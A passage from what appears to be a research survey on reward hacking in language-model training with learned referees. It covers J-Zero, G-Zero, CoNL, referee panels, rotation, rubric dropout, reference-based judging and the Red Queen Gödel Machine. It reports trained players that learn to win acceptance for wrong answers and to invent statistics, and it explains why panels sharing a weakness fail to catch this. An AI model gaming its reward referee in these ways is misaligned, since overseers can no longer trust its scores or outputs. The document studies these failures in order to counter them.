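| Referee updated on role-asymmetry pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Referee updated on subtask-amplification pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Referee updated on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The frozen referee alone produced about 60% of the improvement on open-ended tasks. For the first three rounds, the solver did about equally well with either referee. Then it levelled off with the frozen referee but kept improving through the tenth round with the updated one. Chu and colleagues think the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen referee could distinguish.

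Other language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, gave all the open-ended scores, so the scores may partly reflect preferences these judges share with the referee. The 1.66-point improvement on checkable tasks is smaller but depends less on preference.

Benchmark scores also determined when training stopped. Chu and colleagues ended each run once its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. They applied the rule to every method, so it doesn't obviously favour J-Zero. But each reported score is close to the best the run achieved, and designers with a new open-ended task would have no such benchmark for deciding when to stop.

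The benefit also varied with the choice of models. With a frozen 3-billion-parameter referee, the open-ended average was 19.58, 3.2 points higher than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter one. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from updating the larger referee. Updating the smaller referee raised the average to 22.33.

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct played both the task-setter and the solver, J-Zero raised its open-ended average only from 16.97 to 17.32. Unlike the Qwen base models, Llama had already learned to follow instructions, so some of the large Qwen gains may come from learning to answer like an assistant. J-Zero is good evidence that a referee can keep learning for ten rounds without obvious collapse, but weaker evidence about how much people would notice the difference in the solver's answers.

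### G-Zero and CoNL

Designers can also avoid the choice by removing the referee. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the task-setter writes a query and a short hint. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, then trains with DPO to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. It should eventually write such answers without the hint.

The task-setter earns more when its hint makes the solver's unaided answer less probable. For an answer of T tokens, the reward is based on

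δ = (1/T) · Σ [log P(token | query) − log P(token | query, hint)],

where each probability also depends on the preceding tokens. If the hint typically halves the probability of each token, δ is about 0.69. Deductions for long hints and repeated queries prevent the task-setter from raising its reward cheaply. For the solver's training, Huang and colleagues keep only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because a hint with a very large effect may have given the answer away.

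However, δ measures how much the hint changes the answer, and the change may not be an improvement. A hint to write like a pirate would also make the original answer much less probable. Huang and colleagues prove that the solver approaches the best possible player, but only if the answers with hints are usually better.

After two rounds, the overall average rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, with another Qwen model as judge, Llama improved from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. In Chu and colleagues' own comparison, G-Zero improved open-ended scores by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the scores declined after the second round. Training without a referee removes one source of exploitation, but it also removes the only part of the loop that might have detected a bad answer.

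*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) introduces CoNL, a method that trains a model's judging through conversation. Four copies of one model, each prompted to take a different approach, propose solutions. Each copy then ranks the solutions without seeing the others' rankings and writes critiques. The copies then revise their solutions and rank them again.

A Bradley–Terry model converts each set of rankings into scores. If a solution's score rises after the revision, every copy that criticised it earns the increase. In one example, a copy pointed out a counting error, the revised solution rose from 0.43 to 0.71, and the critic earned 0.28. In another, a copy that wrongly objected to a correct proof earned nothing because the score fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The copies also earn rewards for highly ranked solutions and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking.

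Critics get no reward for the initial ranking, because they could otherwise raise their reward by ranking a solution low at first and higher later. When Sui and Hooi removed the blind ranking, the correlation between the final scores and correctness fell from 0.78 to 0.45 on a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 87.1% to 82.5%.

The copies still judge each other, so the method is partly circular. Sui and Hooi answer that a capable starting model's rankings already track quality to some degree, and that an author can defend a sound solution against a bad critique. This seems reasonable when the flaw is a counting error. But if all four copies' rankings favor tidy endings, a critic that suggests adding one will raise the essay's score and be rewarded. Bradley–Terry scores are also relative, so a critic can be rewarded when the other solutions get worse, and may get nothing when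 all four improve equally.

The January 2026 version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* used only tests with checkable answers, and trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 87.1%, compared with 78.8% when training used the same kind of conversation but rewarded only agreement with the majority. The critiques led the models to correct 82.4% of wrong solutions and damage 3.1% of correct ones. On harder competition problems, they corrected 41.2% and damaged 9.4%. The later conference version also reports better results than other label-free methods on creative writing, health advice and research planning.

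### One set of weights for playing and judging

Self-rewarding models and CoNL use the same weights to write and to judge. Yuan and colleagues hoped that progress at one task would carry over to the other, but the tasks can also interfere. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs. They trained only an adapter, a set of added weights about 1% the size of the model. They trained one version on the results of running the programs against tests, and the other also on comparing programs and repairing faulty ones.

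With the added tasks, the share of training programs that passed rose from 59.3% to 69.6% between the first and sixth iterations, but the pass rate on HumanEval, a separate set of problems, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. By the fifth iteration, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 34 times as large as it was without the added tasks. The programs it wrote in training shrank from 185 tokens to 86 by the end, while those written without the added tasks stayed near 180.

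The change in the model's behaviour is clearer than the loss of ability. In the fifth iteration, the two versions' HumanEval scores differed by only about four of 164 problems, and each version was run only once. The version with added tasks also took more training steps. Its rewards came from executed tests, so no learned referee could drift, and repairing programs had twenty times the weight of comparing them. The experiment therefore shows that training one adapter on very different tasks can pull a player away from its original behaviour, but it provides little evidence about judging in particular. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest a separate adapter for each job, which they have not tested. J-Zero already keeps its referee in a separate model.

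### Choosing the update speed, the data and the rollback

Freezing the referee is safer when designers have no trustworthy new labels, because an updated referee would have little to learn from except its own verdicts. A frozen referee can still receive new information. Kwan and colleagues, for example, give theirs source documents to use when writing rubrics.

When good labels are available, the players should probably train against a fixed referee for a while before each referee update. J-Zero alternates 20 player steps with 8 referee steps, and its referee learns at half the players' rate. Sarr had the best results with one referee update per ten player updates. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because the models and batches differ so much. A cautious approach is to start with long intervals between referee updates and shorten them only if the referee stops distinguishing between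 drafts that people can still rank.

The referee needs to be trained on the players' recent work. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports larger gains from training the referee on the current player's responses, while further training on the original player's responses could make the referee worse. As with discriminators, keeping some older texts in the training data can prevent the referee from forgetting the players' earlier tricks.

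When a pair's label is based on how the pair was made, designers should check the labels on a sample of each kind of pair before every update. This check would have let J-Zero leave out its subtask-amplification pairs until the fourth round, when most of their labels had become correct. Designers could also train the referee on pairs made up of a sound essay and a copy with a planted error, which are already useful for testing referees. The labels on these pairs stay correct however much the players improve.

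A higher reward after an update is not evidence that the referee has improved, because a more lenient referee would also raise the reward. *HarnessRL* (2026) uses a stricter test for rubric changes. If a criterion has been rewarding something other than quality, the revised rubric must lower the scores of the recorded answers that prompted the change. Suppose a rubric gives a point for citing statistics, and the players have started inventing them. A revision that requires a traceable source should lower the scores of the saved essays with invented figures. If their scores stay the same, the revision has failed, regardless of the average reward in later rounds.

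In *HarnessRL*, the model call that proposes a change never decides whether to accept it. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise compares reward systems before carrying a change into later training. Designers can also test a new referee against an anchor before it replaces the old one.

They should also save the players and the referee together at every update. If the new referee turns out to reward invented figures, restoring only the old one leaves players that have already learned to invent them, and the old referee may not detect the inventions. Sarr's resets restored only the referee, which may be one reason for their mixed results. Returning both to the last good round loses some training time but also undoes what the players learned from the faulty referee.

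## Using panels and rotating referees

A panel requires players to satisfy several models, rather than a single referee that designers either freeze or keep training. Suppose one referee misses invented traffic figures when the tone is confident, while another checks figures but overrates tidy endings. If their errors are independent, an essay that gets past the first will often fail with the second.

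The panel's verdicts have to become a single reward. If each of three referees either accepts or rejects an essay, designers can combine the verdicts in several ways:

- Under the average rule, the reward is the share of referees that accept.
- Under the majority rule, the reward is 1 if more than half accept and 0 otherwise.
- Under the all-must-accept rule, the reward is 1 only if every referee accepts. With scores instead of yes/no verdicts, the equivalent is to take the lowest score.

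If two of three referees accept an essay, it earns 2/3 under averaging, 1 under majority vote, and 0 if all three must accept. Requiring all three to accept is the strictest rule with bad essays, but it also rejects more good ones. If each referee independently accepts 95% of good essays, all three accept only 86%. And when none of a player's drafts passes, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Averaging preserves more of the differences between drafts. But with numerical scores, a referee whose scores run from 2 to 9 will outweigh one whose scores run from 6 to 7, so designers should first put the scores on a common scale.

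### What a shared weakness does to a panel

Suppose half of the bad essays look plausible. Each referee accepts a plausible bad essay with probability 0.9 and any other bad essay with probability 0.1, so it accepts 50% of bad essays overall. If the referees erred independently, all three would accept 0.5³ = 12.5% of them. But they tend to accept the same essays, and the true rate is

½ · 0.9³ + ½ · 0.1³ = 36.5%.

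Training makes this worse because plausible essays earn more reward. Once all the players' bad essays look plausible, the three referees together accept 72.9% of them (0.9³).

| Rule | Average reward for a bad essay at first | Once all bad essays look plausible |
|---|---|---|
| One referee | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| All must accept | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The majority rule ends up worse than a single referee, because the vote overrules the occasional referee that correctly rejects a plausible essay.

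Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, generalises this example. (The GSM8K self-play experiment with the hidden answer key comes from the same paper.) Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) the probabilities that each referee accepts it. Zhou assumes that these probabilities never fall as s rises, and that the verdicts are independent once s is fixed. It follows that

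E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)].

The left side is the share of wrong answers that all three referees accept, which is 36.5% in the example. The right side is what that share would be if the referees judged independently, which is 12.5%.

Zhou then considers every rule under which an extra acceptance never lowers the reward, which includes all the rules above. Each referee can be modeled as drawing a random threshold in advance and accepting an answer if its q(s) reaches it. Making the answer more plausible can turn a rejection into an acceptance, but never the reverse, so the panel's reward can't fall. Where every referee accepts nearly all wrong answers, the panel does too.

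Assuming that the referees' verdicts are independent at a given s favours the panel, since any further link between the referees would make them accept more wrong answers together. The assumption that every referee responds to the same scale of plausibility is more doubtful. A confident tone might make one referee more likely to accept an essay and another less likely, so a panel could block essays that either would accept alone. The argument also doesn't apply if one member of the panel rejects every kind of wrong answer the players can produce, however plausible. It therefore doesn't establish how well a particular panel will work, but it does show that a cleverer voting rule can't correct a weakness that all the referees share.

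### Zhou's panels in training

For the GSM8K self-play runs, Zhou had models from three families score the 4-billion-parameter player's wrong answers on the full test set, before and after training. In one run, the shares they accepted were:

| Referee | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training referee | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

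After training, the strict panel accepted only slightly fewer wrong answers than Llama did alone. If its members' errors had been independent, it would have accepted 47% of wrong answers. The table shows the run most favourable to the panel, which accepted an average of 65% over three runs.

The player in these runs had never trained against the panel. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, on a smaller set of 128 questions. The panel's discrimination fell from 0.36 to 0.06, and the player's accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a larger model that had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%, compared with 77% after training against the single 4-billion-parameter referee. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it makes sense that a player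 that has to convince three referees would learn errors that also convince others.

These referees are small, and the answer format kept the player's accuracy artificially low. Panels did better on programs that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with full reasoning, though the model had not been trained against any referee. The strictest of three referees accepted 26% of the wrong programs, and the panel accepted 16%. If the referees' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 7%, so it achieved roughly half of the hoped-for improvement.

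### Earlier evidence in favour of panels

Panels of reward models, called ensembles, can help reduce over-optimisation (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that optimising a player against one reward model did not raise its score under another trained on the same data. Some of the flaws that players exploit are therefore specific to one referee, and a panel can dilute their effect.

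Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models pretrained separately from different random starting points made a better ensemble than models that differed only in their fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

Large ensembles may be unnecessary. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five. It also reports that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three full models, and that both reduced the fall in quality seen with a single reward model. As in much of this work, quality meant the score from a larger reward model.

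Researchers then applied the idea to general-purpose language models used as judges. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six datasets. That study tested the panels as evaluators, without training a player to exploit them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

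A standard formula estimates how many independent referees a panel of N is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ).

If ρ is 0, the panel is worth N votes, and if ρ is 1, it is worth a single vote.

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more referees could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent referees of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

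The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for its average member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These results are consistent with the success of the juries because, as Kohli notes, the juries had been compared with the average judge. A panel protects designers who don't know which referee is best, but those with enough labelled examples to find out may do just as well with that referee alone.

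Choosing more capable panel members does not stop them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and they report even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes and choose the voting rule. Adding a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models, which are cheaper than language-model judges, made largely the same errors.

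The number of effective votes can also mislead when the panel supplies a training reward. In the example with plausible essays, the three referees' errors on bad essays initially have a correlation of 0.64, so the panel is worth 1.3 votes. Once every bad essay looks plausible, the correlation drops to zero because the remaining differences between verdicts are random. The panel is now worth three full votes by the formula, although it accepts twice as many bad essays as before. Designers would learn more from the share of the players' latest bad outputs that the whole panel accepts.

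That requires some way of knowing which outputs are bad, since the referees' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If three referees give an essay 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three scored it 3 points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. Agreement between referees is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and high disagreement may come from errors that averaging would cancel.

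Afrin and Shihab also had panels choose the best of 32 answers to GSM8K questions. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single referees did on average, and they overestimated the chosen answers less. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the referees by their errors were not clearly better than a plain average. However, only 41% of the questions had a correct answer among the 32, because the model that wrote them was weak, so differences between these rules would be hard to detect.

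### Good work that every referee rejects

The referees on a panel can also all reject the same good outputs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two players, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. To teach the players to abstain, Yue and Vance made the referees strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained player's answers.

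The referees were especially likely to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. On questions outside the training set, players trained against single referees abstained on 53–82% of the former capitals that the Qwen model had answered correctly before training, and on 89–98% of those that the Llama model had. With a majority vote of five referees as the reward, the figures were 85% and 95%. When Yue and Vance instead rejected answers at random, so that players abstained about as often overall as those with single referees, the figures were only 19% and 50%.

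The vote failed because the referees tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four referees rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Only twelve of the 750 training questions asked for a former capital that the player could name, and the panel rejected ten or eleven of those answers.

Single referees at their more lenient default settings caused little or no such loss, so the problem depends on strictness. If the same thing happened with essays, a panel whose members all undervalue satire could teach a player to stop writing it, and requiring every member to accept an essay would make this more likely. Yue and Vance have not shown that this happens in open-ended writing. In the only other task they tried, which involved refusals, the referees' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

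### Rotating the referees

Running three referees costs about three times as much as running one. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained against a single judge because using more would have multiplied the fees and delays. Rotation uses several referees but only one at a time.

If designers draw one of N referees at random for each batch, the expected reward for an essay is

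(J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N.

When one referee is picked at random for each prompt, a trick that works on only one of three referees earns its reward a third of the time. Its average reward is the same as when all three scores are averaged, so random rotation should leave shared weaknesses just as exploitable. Rotation requires fewer referee calls than averaging but makes the reward noisier. All drafts for one prompt need the same referee, because otherwise a draft could win by drawing a lenient one.

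When the referee changes once per round, the player has time within each round to learn that referee's particular weaknesses. The next referee may penalize the tricks that exploited them, but the player can then learn new ones, and the final player is likely to keep the tricks that worked on the last referee. Shorter rounds should reduce this problem.

Some methods choose the referee instead of rotating it blindly. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to pick one of several reward models for each batch, based on the prompts and on how well each model has worked so far. On general instructions, the resulting player won 71% of comparisons against a player trained on the reward models in sequence, 73% against one trained on their combined scores, and 56% against one trained on the best single model. These results hint that plain rotation did worse than the best single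 referee. However, the algorithm favours reward models whose preferences the player learns easily, so it could also favour one that consistently prefers long answers.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choose a reward model for each pair of responses. They start from labelled preferences, which show where each reward model is reliable, and keep updating how they choose during training. They report better results than with single reward models, ensembles or LASeR. Routing is useful when one referee judges stories better and another judges arguments better. But if stories always go to the same referee, a player can learn its weaknesses.

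Designers can also vary the judge's instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, can draw the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a player can't adapt to one wording. The judge is still the same model, though, so any blind spots that don't depend on the wording remain.

### The nearest test of rotation

No published experiment appears to rotate whole referees during training and use hidden answers to measure whether the players exploit them less. The closest is *Rubric Dropout*, in which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the same referee but vary the scoring criteria. At each training step, they randomly drop about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria and score all drafts for that prompt on the rest.

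Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which drafts do better on average, but it changes how reliably they do so. Suppose one draft leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both drafts lead by 2 points on average. The first draft's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues suspect that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, but they have not shown that this is the mechanism. Randomly rotating referees might help in the same way, even though the expected reward is the same as a panel's average.

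They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as referee, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the players on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter player, dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. The science score then fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it, so players still exploited the referee, but less.

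Dropping similar criteria together worked even better. If three criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Rotating between referees with the same weakness would presumably help little for the same reason. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and another language model measured the quality, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

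Claude served here as a sealed referee, one that designers keep out of training and use only to check the training referee's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues did the same with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each of which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. A sealed referee is useful only if it doesn't share the training referee's weaknesses. Zhou's unused Qwen3-14B approved more and more wrong answers, so its verdicts would have seemed to confirm that the player was improving.

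A proper test of rotation would start with tasks with hidden answers and a player known to improve when rewarded for correct ones. Researchers would train copies of this player against each of three referees alone, against their average, against all three under the all-must-accept rule, against a random referee per batch, and against a new referee each round in several orders. Each copy would receive the same number of updates. After every round, researchers would use the hidden answers to measure the player's accuracy and each referee's false-positive rate, and a sealed referee would score the same outputs. Each condition would need at least five runs, since two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no inflation even with a single referee.

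Repeating the test with two sets of referees, one similar and one dissimilar but both equally accurate at the start, would show how much the benefit depends on diversity. If random rotation did as well as the average of three referees, designers could get most of a panel's protection with a third of the referee computation. For essays, people would have to compare the final players' work, because a lower acceptance rate could also mean that rotation had made the players' writing bland.

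## Tying verdicts to checks, references and human audits

Adding more referees can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Catching one requires a verdict that depends on something other than how good the text looks to a model. For the essay on charging drivers, a program can count the words and look up each quotation in its source. A referee can work out how far traffic fell in a trial before it sees the essay's figure. Designers can supply a good existing essay for comparison, and people can grade whole essays, though only a small sample of them. Methods that cover more of the essay generally depend more on somebody's judgement.

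### Rule-based checks and mixed rewards

A word count is just as accurate for a charming essay as for a dull one, but it measures nothing else. Designers therefore combine such checks with a referee's score. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, did this for creative writing. One referee, a Bradley–Terry model trained on 200,000 labelled comparisons, scored the quality of the writing. A second model turned the prompt's requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory opening sentence, into a checklist, and a text passed only if it met every item. (A program would be more reliable for many of these items, since language models can miscount words.)

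The simplest mixture averages the two scores. But then a beautifully written essay that is far too long may still earn more than a plain one of the right length. Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from every draft that fails the checklist, large enough to push it below the group's average, so that its GRPO advantage is always negative. If k of n drafts fail, S is the sum of all the scores and M is the highest score among the failing drafts, the penalty must be at least

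δ = (n·M + n·γ − S) / (n − k),

where γ is the required distance below the new average. Suppose three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks the word limit. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the first draft.

The same rule can reinforce dull writing. If two drafts score 9 but break the limit, and a third scores 4 but keeps to it, the penalty of 8 lowers the first two scores to 1. The third draft then has the only positive advantage. When every draft fails, Liao and colleagues discard the prompt.

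The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude-4-Opus judged the comparisons with reference texts, which human experts had picked as the best of six models' responses.

| Reward | Wins against reference texts | Complex instructions followed | Simple checkable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
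| Checklist only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Quality with the penalty | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The player trained only on writing quality wrote better but followed instructions less well, and its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. The player trained only on the checklist followed instructions better but wrote less well. The penalty's lead is partly due to a filter that drops prompts whose drafts all score very high or very low. Without the filter, the win rate was 9.3%. People also compared texts for 200 prompts. The player trained with the penalty won 45.5% of comparisons against the quality-only player and 33.5% against the player trained with the averaged reward. Because ties were possible, a player with a win rate below 50% can still have won more often than it lost.

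Players may improve only what the designers check, and this could also happen when the checks cover facts. If an essay earns a point for every figure with a traceable source, the player can fill it with accurate but irrelevant figures. If the reward is the share of figures that are traceable, a single traceable figure is enough for full marks. Neither reward penalises an essay that cites only the one favourable study out of ten. It is probably safer to use checks as conditions than as goals, so that an invented figure disqualifies an essay but extra sourced figures earn nothing.

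### Answers the referee commits to first

When a question has one right answer, the referee can work it out independently. Zhou tested several ways of getting it to do so in the GSM8K experiment, after self-play had taught the 4-billion-parameter player to get nearly all its wrong answers accepted. Zhou first told the referee to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

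Zhou then required the referee to write its own answer before comparing it with the player's, and accepted the player's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the referee could see the player's answer throughout. The referee's own answers were right 97% of the time. The same change raised a Llama referee's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91. These models could solve the problems, but their verdicts had depended too much on the player's answer.

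Hiding the player's answer altogether worked equally well. On the full test set, this "blind" referee accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. Some of the benefit may come from a larger token limit. In the runs with Gemma as the player, the blind referee could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary one had 256 for its whole verdict.

A referee that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Let s be its accuracy on the questions that the player got wrong. If it answers independently of the player,

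FPR ≤ 1 − s.

Zhou's referee solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The referee that Zhou only told to recompute had a rate ten times as high, which shows that the player's answers were influencing the referee's.

This bound gets looser as the player improves, because the referee also gets wrong a growing share of the questions the player still misses. Suppose the player learns to give the referee's answer to every question. It is then right 93% of the time, and the referee accepts all its wrong answers. Even so, accepted wrong answers can't make up more than 7% of all answers. With an ordinary referee, the limit in the main GSM8K runs was about 80%.

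Committing to its own answer first doesn't help a referee that can't do the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, having the 1.7-billion-parameter model sketch its own solution first widened the gap between approval and true success from 59 percentage points to 64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter referee, the gap shrank from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter one did no better. Two correct programs can look different, so the referee still has to judge a program that doesn't match its own.

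Zhou also used the blind referee's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the blind referee accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary referee's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. It also prevented inflation in all three runs with Gemma as the player. Although the new reward prevented exploitation, the player's accuracy hardly changed. In effect, the referee provided an answer key that was 93% correct. Training on this key teaches the player to agree with the referee, which is of little use if the aim is to surpass it.

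An essay has no single answer to match, so a referee that wrote its own essay and accepted only similar ones would reject good essays that argued differently. Zhou suggests that referees could commit to a rubric or an executable test instead, but has not tried this. For the essay on charging drivers, the referee could answer a list of factual questions from a traffic study before reading any drafts, then check only the drafts' figures against its answers. It could also fix its criteria in advance, as the referee in SCOPE does. This stops a draft from influencing the criteria, but a plausible draft can still mislead the referee about whether it meets them.

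### Comparing drafts with a reference text

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested something close to committing first on open-ended instructions. They had 11 open-weight models pick the better response in pairs that people had already compared. The models agreed with people 72.3% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 73.3% when they wrote their own response first, so a step that nearly eliminated false positives in arithmetic made almost no difference here.

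A reference response from a stronger model, GPT-4o, helped more, but only with instructions on how to use it. Just adding it to the prompt raised agreement to 74.0%. When the prompt also told judges to check facts against the reference and compare how well each response matched it, agreement reached 79.1%. Agreement was 73.7% with a similar prompt that left out the reference. Weak judges gained the most, with Llama-3-8B improving from 60.1% to 77.5% and Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

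Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote responses to 60,000 prompts for about $40. Two small models first learned to imitate these responses and then trained with DPO on their own verdicts, either with or without the references in view. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, the scores were:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 48.8 |
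| Plus own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Plus own verdicts with references | 73.1 | 70.0 |

Showing the judges the references added about five points, much less than the DPO stage itself added. The benefit was substantial for coding and mathematics. For creative tasks, it was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scored 84.8, higher than either player, so the experiment can't show whether references still help a player whose answers are already as good as the references.

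References could well hold back a player whose writing goes beyond them. The prompt told judges to discourage material that went beyond the reference, which counters padding but would also penalize an essay for a strong argument that the reference lacks. The same problem exists for factual questions. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without references tend to accept wrong answers, while judges given only a reference give low scores to correct answers that it omits.

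An audit in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, measured this strictness. A judge model graded GPT-4o's responses against the official answers, and two of the authors then graded the same responses. The judge accepted about 3% of the responses that the humans marked wrong and rejected 15% of those they marked right, including some that were correct but not specific enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates another problem, which is that a judge may fail to follow the reference because of its prior knowledge.

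For essays, it seems better to extract facts and requirements from several references that take different positions than to reward resemblance to one of them. The referee can then penalise a wrong figure without penalising an unusual argument.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Human judgement can also decide which referee grades the players. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) replace a referee only if the new one does better on a fixed set of labelled examples. The title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, and to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too. J-Zero, by contrast, trains its referee without human labels, on pairs that it constructs itself.

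The system changes the prompts and code around a language model but never its weights. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each of which contains a player, such as a paper writer, a referee, such as a reviewer, and a "meta-agent" that can edit them both. At each step, the system either has the meta-agent create an edited copy of a promising workspace or tests an existing one on a task. The search is divided into epochs:

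1. During an epoch, the system freezes one referee, which grades all the players' work.
2. Meanwhile, the edited workspaces produce challengers, and the system scores them on examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the referee only if it has a higher score on these examples. In a tie, the old referee stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old referee. It keeps the work itself, which the new referee can grade later.

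The score in the third step is deliberately cautious, so that a lucky start alone is not enough for a challenger to replace the incumbent. For a referee with S correct and F wrong verdicts, the score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a value that the referee's true accuracy probably exceeds. A challenger with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it does not replace an incumbent with 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

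Without the erasure in the fourth step, a writer that had earned a high rank from a lenient reviewer would keep it under a stricter one. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of workspaces hardly changed after a replacement. Erasure is harder to copy when training changes a player's weights, because designers would have to restore an earlier version of the player.

### Papers, proofs and programs under the new referees

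In the paper-writing experiment, the writer received a title and abstract and produced a full paper. The labels were real accept-or-reject decisions on human papers. Iacob and colleagues compared the resulting writers with one found by a search that used a fixed reviewer. A panel of four model reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The panel accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-reviewer search. It accepted 38.8% from the new system's writer found with about the same amount of search, and 40.5% from the system's best writer, which took roughly five times as much search to find.

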